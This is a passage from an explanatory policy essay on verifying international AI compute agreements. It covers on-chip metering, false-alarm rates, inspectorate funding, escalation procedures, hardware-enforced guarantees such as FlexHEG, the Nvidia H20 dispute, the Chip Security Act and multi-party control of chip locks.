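Metering computing on the chip itself involves the same trade-off. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, and Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest way to meter computing. He also considers it the weakest against a determined opponent, because the counters were designed for finding faults and the chip's owner can access them through the chip's control software.

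In the earlier invented example, A needed a 20 per cent chance of catching B to deter it. A check that costs $1 million and has a 2 per cent chance of catching B would not change B's decision. Ten such checks would have a combined chance of 18 per cent if each used different evidence. If all ten relied on the same company records, B could defeat them with one set of false records, and A would have spent $10 million for the same 2 per cent chance.

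A cheap check can also create expensive follow-up work. Ansari reports that software has distinguished AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy in tests where nobody tried to fool it. If such software checked 1,000 harmless jobs a day and misjudged 5 per cent of them, it would raise 50 false alarms a day. If each took an engineer earning $300,000 a year one working day to investigate, the follow-up would cost about $22 million a year, more than the 1 per cent slowdown.

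Cheap checks are still useful within one country, where a company that faces large fines and has thousands of employees may be unwilling to falsify its bills. Between rival states they can serve as a cross-check, but A shouldn't count them towards the 20 per cent unless someone has tried to get false evidence past them and failed.

### Who should pay

IAEA members share the cost of nuclear inspections mainly according to their wealth, not the number of plants they have. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) bases its proposed shares for 2026 on what each state pays to the United Nations. The largest payer's basic share is 25 per cent, or about €43 million of the €172.4 million that members owe for verification. Some poorer states still pay only 88 per cent of their basic share, and 32 other states pay extra to make up the difference.

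Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that has chemical weapons, or plants that made them, must reimburse the treaty's organisation for verifying them. These payments should total only about €250,000 in 2026. All member states share the cost of inspecting ordinary chemical plants.

Under the INF Treaty, the host provided food, lodging and transport for short visits, while the inspecting side paid the living costs of its staff at the missile factory. A and B could copy this arrangement, with each paying its own permanent inspectors so that neither could weaken the other's by withholding money.

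An international inspectorate would be more vulnerable to members withholding money. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* says that members still owed the IAEA €124.2 million, nearly a third of what it had asked them to pay for 2025. According to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, the United States and China together provide 45 per cent of the agency's budget, and both have increasingly paid late. The agency's head had warned in June that without significant payments soon, the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations.

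An AI inspectorate would most need to inspect these two countries. If it depended on them in the same way, either could reduce inspections of itself by paying late, without openly refusing any. The IAEA's secretariat has proposed a larger reserve equal to one month of the regular budget, or about €37 million, which is less than a third of the money outstanding. An AI inspectorate would be safer if states had to pay a full year in advance.

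The inspectorate could also charge one cent per chip-hour, which would cost B $8.8 million a year, or half a per cent of the value of its computing. The same charge on two million chips would raise $175 million a year, slightly more than the IAEA spends on verification. The inspectorate's income would grow with the number of chips it had to monitor. B would have a reason to declare fewer chips, but hiding 20,000 would save it only $1.8 million a year.

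Such a fee would keep companies from paying their inspectors directly, which can tempt an evaluator to soften its findings. It would not compensate B for lost computing or delay. A richer state could offer to cover those losses too, if it wanted the agreement more than its rival did. B would then have to prove how much computing it had lost, which would reveal more about how it uses its chips.

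## What to do about a suspicious finding

Suppose state A's inspectors re-run 10,000 of state B's answers a day, and one check in 1,000 fails even though B has kept the rule. B then faces ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. To cut this to about four a year, the inspectors would need a false-alarm rate of roughly one in a million. If they checked only 300 answers a day, a rate of one in 27,000 would be enough.

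Frequent alarms expose more secrets because inspectors can settle an alarm only by looking more closely at the work behind it. Baker and colleagues note, for example, that some models divide their work among internal parts called experts and send a request to whichever suitable expert is free, so an answer can depend on what other people asked at the same moment. Re-running the whole group of requests together solves this problem. If inspectors did this after each failed check and a group held 50 conversations, ten alarms a day would bring about 180,000 extra conversations a year into the sealed room, compared with about 200 for four alarms a year.

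Frequent false alarms also weaken support for the inspections. B's engineers have to explain each one, and politicians in A who oppose the agreement can cite 3,650 suspected violations a year. A's officials may stop paying attention to the alarms. If an unapproved model produced one in 10,000 of B's answers, the checks would catch it about once a day, amid ten false alarms.

### Telling a mistake from a breach

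Inspectors can start by running a failed check again. Baker and colleagues recommend this for random hardware faults, such as a memory cell that changes its value. If one check in 1,000 failed at random, only one in a million would fail twice. But the studies they cite found at most about 30 such memory errors per billion hours of operation, so hardware will cause very few alarms. Most false alarms will probably have causes that repeating the check doesn't remove. If B's engineers recorded the wrong software version, the check will fail every time until someone finds the mistake.

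A could instead respond to the number of mismatches in a day. Suppose a trial period shows that honest work at B's site produces ten a day on average. A could then open an inquiry only when the count exceeds 20. Chance alone would cause that on about one day in 600, so an honest B would face an inquiry less than once a year on average. B would still have little room to cheat. If it used the equivalent of 100 chips to run an unapproved model and recorded the work as an approved model's, it would add about ten mismatches a day, and the count would exceed 20 on more than two days in five.

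The method depends on an honest trial, but B has a reason to keep careless records during it, because a high normal rate of mismatches would hide later cheating. A should ask B to explain some of the mismatches from the trial too, and lower the threshold as B's records improve. A should still open an inquiry whenever a file is missing or doesn't match its hash.

### From a question to a penalty

Baker and colleagues list five responses to an ambiguous finding, from least to most severe. They don't always say who should decide, so the last column of this table is a suggestion for A and B.

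| Response | What A learns | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | B's explanation and whatever B offers to support it | Either state may ask |
| Focused investigation | More of the usual yes-or-no results, all about one hall or team | A's inspectors, up to a limit in the treaty |
| More intrusive access | Detailed results, and in the end perhaps B's code | Both states together |
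| Temporary pause | That the suspect chips are off, and so when B can't use them | A may demand it; a neutral panel rules if B objects |
| Partial penalty | Nothing new | The states that enforce the treaty, on a scale agreed beforehand |

A standing commission of experts can handle requests for clarification, because a question raised there is routine and not an accusation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up such a commission under their 1972 agreements on strategic arms. In 1973 the Americans asked about new silos at Soviet missile fields, which might have been meant for extra missiles. The Soviets answered that they were launch control posts, and the United States eventually agreed.

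Suppose A counts 40 mismatches in one day, mostly from a hall of 2,000 chips. B says its engineers updated the software there and forgot to record it. A can easily test this by having the sealed room run the 40 answers again with the updated software. If 38 now match, the matter is probably closed. If only five do, inspectors could draw ten times as many checks from that hall and interview more of its staff. Baker and colleagues point out that B has a reason to keep good records because such an inquiry is expensive. Nuclear inspectors respond similarly to some unclear findings by having a plant account for all its material again, which is slow and costly.

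Secrets are most at risk when A asks for more than yes-or-no results. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some of the users' data. They would expand access gradually, starting with B's employees who already know the work and ending, if necessary, with A's inspectors reading B's code. B might reasonably want the right to refuse that last step and accept a pause instead.

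At $2 per chip-hour, pausing the one hall would cost B about $670,000 a week, compared with $34 million for the whole site. How soon A should demand a pause depends on the limit. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, A can spend months on questions, because 2,000 chips would need years to exceed it. Under a limit of 10²⁴, A may have to demand the pause before asking its questions.

Partial penalties are meant for a state that breaks the rule through many small steps, each of which could pass for an accident. Their size is hard to get right. Suppose B gains 1 from each step, the agreement's net benefit to B is 6 a year before these penalties, and honest work leads to four unresolved findings a year. A penalty below 1 per finding wouldn't deter B, while one above 1.5 would leave an honest B worse off than with no agreement. With six unresolved findings a year, no penalty could both deter B and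 leave an honest B better off with the agreement.

It is also unclear who could penalize a great power, because the United States and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council. A would probably respond instead by suspending some of its own obligations, for example by running 2,000 chips unmonitored for a month. If the treaty sets the scale of such responses, B is less likely to mistake a limited one for the end of the agreement.

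### The inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for serious accusations. A member can ask another to explain itself within ten days. It can also request a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory, whether declared or not:

1. The accusing state sends its reasons to the head of the OPCW and to an executive council of 41 members.
2. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead.
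3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team enters the country. It can't refuse the visit, but it can use managed access to protect its secrets.
4. The inspectors may spend up to 84 hours on the inspection, or longer if the host agrees.
5. The council considers whether the accused broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused the procedure. An abuser may have to bear the costs.

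A suspected state would need 31 votes to stop an inspection, so a few allies can't block it. Yet no member is known to have requested one. Specialists have offered several explanations. The accused state has days to remove evidence, so an inspection that finds nothing might clear a state that broke the rules. The accuser may have to reveal how its spies learned about the site, and the accused could retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's own sensitive sites. Each year without a request also makes the first one look more hostile.

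States have used milder procedures instead. After the poisonings in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples. In 2021, 45 members put formal questions to Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

The danger of wrongly clearing a cheat is greater with AI, because wiped chips keep no trace of their work, so A would have to rely on evidence such as the hashes it already holds. A and B could avoid the hostility of a first request by copying the INF Treaty, which allowed each side a fixed number of short-notice visits to declared sites, at first 20 a year, without giving a reason. A could then use one of these visits to look into a suspicion without revealing it.

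### Chips that enforce the rule themselves

B could go on cheating while officials argue about what to do, so some researchers would have the hardware block forbidden work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG. An AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could also read part of the AI chip's internal state. The guarantee processor would report only a conclusion, for example that training a model took fewer operations than the limit.

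Blocking is optional. The processor could prevent the chip from running outside an agreed area, or from running large jobs without a valid licence. It could stop a training run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. It could also encrypt a finished model so that only approved chips could run it.

The power to change these rules could belong to the chip's owner alone, to a group of states voting together, or to someone in between. To keep every device up to date, the processor might block its chip unless the owner installed new software regularly, perhaps every three months.

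If anyone tampers with the case, a separate circuit erases the keys the device uses to sign its reports. The circuit could also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep it apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. It might still go off by accident. If that destroyed one chip in 1,000 each year, B would lose 100 chips a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each.

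The argument for automatic blocking is that the threat of punishment doesn't deter everyone. Petrie and colleagues mention terrorists, who may not care about punishment, and powerful states, which may be able to withstand it. However, they expect early versions of automatic blocking to compromise on security and support only simpler rules. Ansari calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure and notes that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. Ansari also cites a review that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

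### China's complaint about the H20

A dispute in 2025 showed how a state may react to the mere suspicion of a lock. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, for China to stay within American export limits. The US government restricted its sale in April and agreed in July to allow it again. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip and submit supporting documents. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to include tracking, and claimed that American experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either.

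Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could exploit a built-in switch. He distinguished such a switch from software that owners choose to install, such as a feature for finding a lost phone. Chinese officials still reportedly discouraged companies from using the H20, though they may also have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia could hardly have proved its denial, because finished chips are so hard to check.

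### The Chip Security Act and location checks

American law may soon require the tracking that worried Beijing. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to keep it in the final bill. Congress had not yet published or passed that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

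The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up in places such as China. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected this, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026). Huizenga's June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the department a year to impose the requirement. The check could be a visit to count the chips, a statement from a reliable company that it still controls them, or a timed signal called a ping.

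To ping a chip, a trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is and cause a false alarm. A chip can look closer than it is only if someone nearer the server can answer in its name. Under Huizenga's version, the department may require companies to report failed checks, but it must first give them reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

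Huizenga also included a clause under which nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch or geofencing (which stops chips from working outside a permitted area). The clause does not ban either, and the final wording may differ.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the committee's March version of the act, though Rehman claims no legal experience. That version calls for "periodic" visits, which a company might be able to predict and prepare for, and doubles the original 180-day deadline. The chip industry objected that tracking might not work at all. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's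 Doubts* (2026).

Nvidia moved ahead of the law on 30 November by announcing that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software sends data from the servers to Nvidia but can't change anything on them. On the two newest generations of chips, it also provides signed proof that the equipment is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia hasn't explained how it will establish a chip's location during government audits. It also hasn't announced penalties for companies that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

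Part of Fleet Intelligence is open source, so owners can read the code that runs on their servers and check that it only collects data. That wouldn't satisfy a government that distrusts the chips in those servers.

### Who would hold the key

If A could lock B's chips on its own, it could shut down B's site just before a war, or threaten to do so in a trade dispute. B would lose $4.8 million worth of computing a day, and much more if hospitals or air defences depended on the site. Anyone who stole A's key could do the same. B would have good reason to reject any equipment with such a lock, even if it could also prove that B was keeping the rule. B might also reject a device that only reports, if A could add a lock later through a software update.

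Baker and colleagues want any enforcement action to require the approval of several parties, which would prevent one state from locking another's chips on its own. Cryptography makes this possible by splitting a key among, say, seven states so that any five can sign an order together. A would then need four other states to lock B's chips, and B could block the order if two others sided with it.

The effect of this arrangement depends on what happens when too few states sign. If the chips run until five states order a lock, three states can keep them running by not signing, but if the chips stop unless five states sign a new update every three months, three states can shut them down the same way. The update rule that Petrie and colleagues describe therefore lets the signers stop the chips, though only once the current update expires. B could ask that a missed update block only new training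 and leave approved models running. One possible safeguard that Petrie and colleagues list is to exempt some work from ever being blocked.

If A and B were the only members, requiring joint approval would let B veto a lock on its own chips. The lock could still stop smugglers or a disobedient company, but not B's government. A vote among more states might come too late, since B's whole site could reach a limit of 10²⁴ operations in seven hours. A voting procedure also couldn't control a hidden switch, which China suspected the H20 contained. A and B would more easily agree on equipment that can report a breach but cannot stop the chips.

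### Promises without penalties

The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September has no penalties. A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) criticises it in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. CFIUS can make companies accept conditions when a foreign investment threatens national security. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

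The former official finds even the accord's verbs too weak. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, and no auditor could show that a company had violated that statement. The companies use "will" only to promise regular meetings about standards. The former official also objects that the accord does not change the companies' commercial incentives to keep advancing their models.

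The deadlines the companies accepted on 3 December partly address this criticism. On 1 January anyone can ask whether a company has hired its auditor. A company that hasn't will be embarrassed, but the accord provides no way to punish it.

Voluntary terms can still help prepare for stricter ones. Companies and auditors can use them to learn how many mismatches honest work produces, which they would need to know before anyone penalized a mismatch. A company can also put part of its promise into a contract with its auditor, who could then sue if the company broke it. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a company that advertised an audit it never held might face legal action even though the accord isn't binding.

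People may also disclose more when they don't expect punishment. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. AI companies could report near misses to a similar body, and A and B could exchange such reports through an incident channel. The pilots' protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, and a state that trained a forbidden model on purpose would have no reason to report it.
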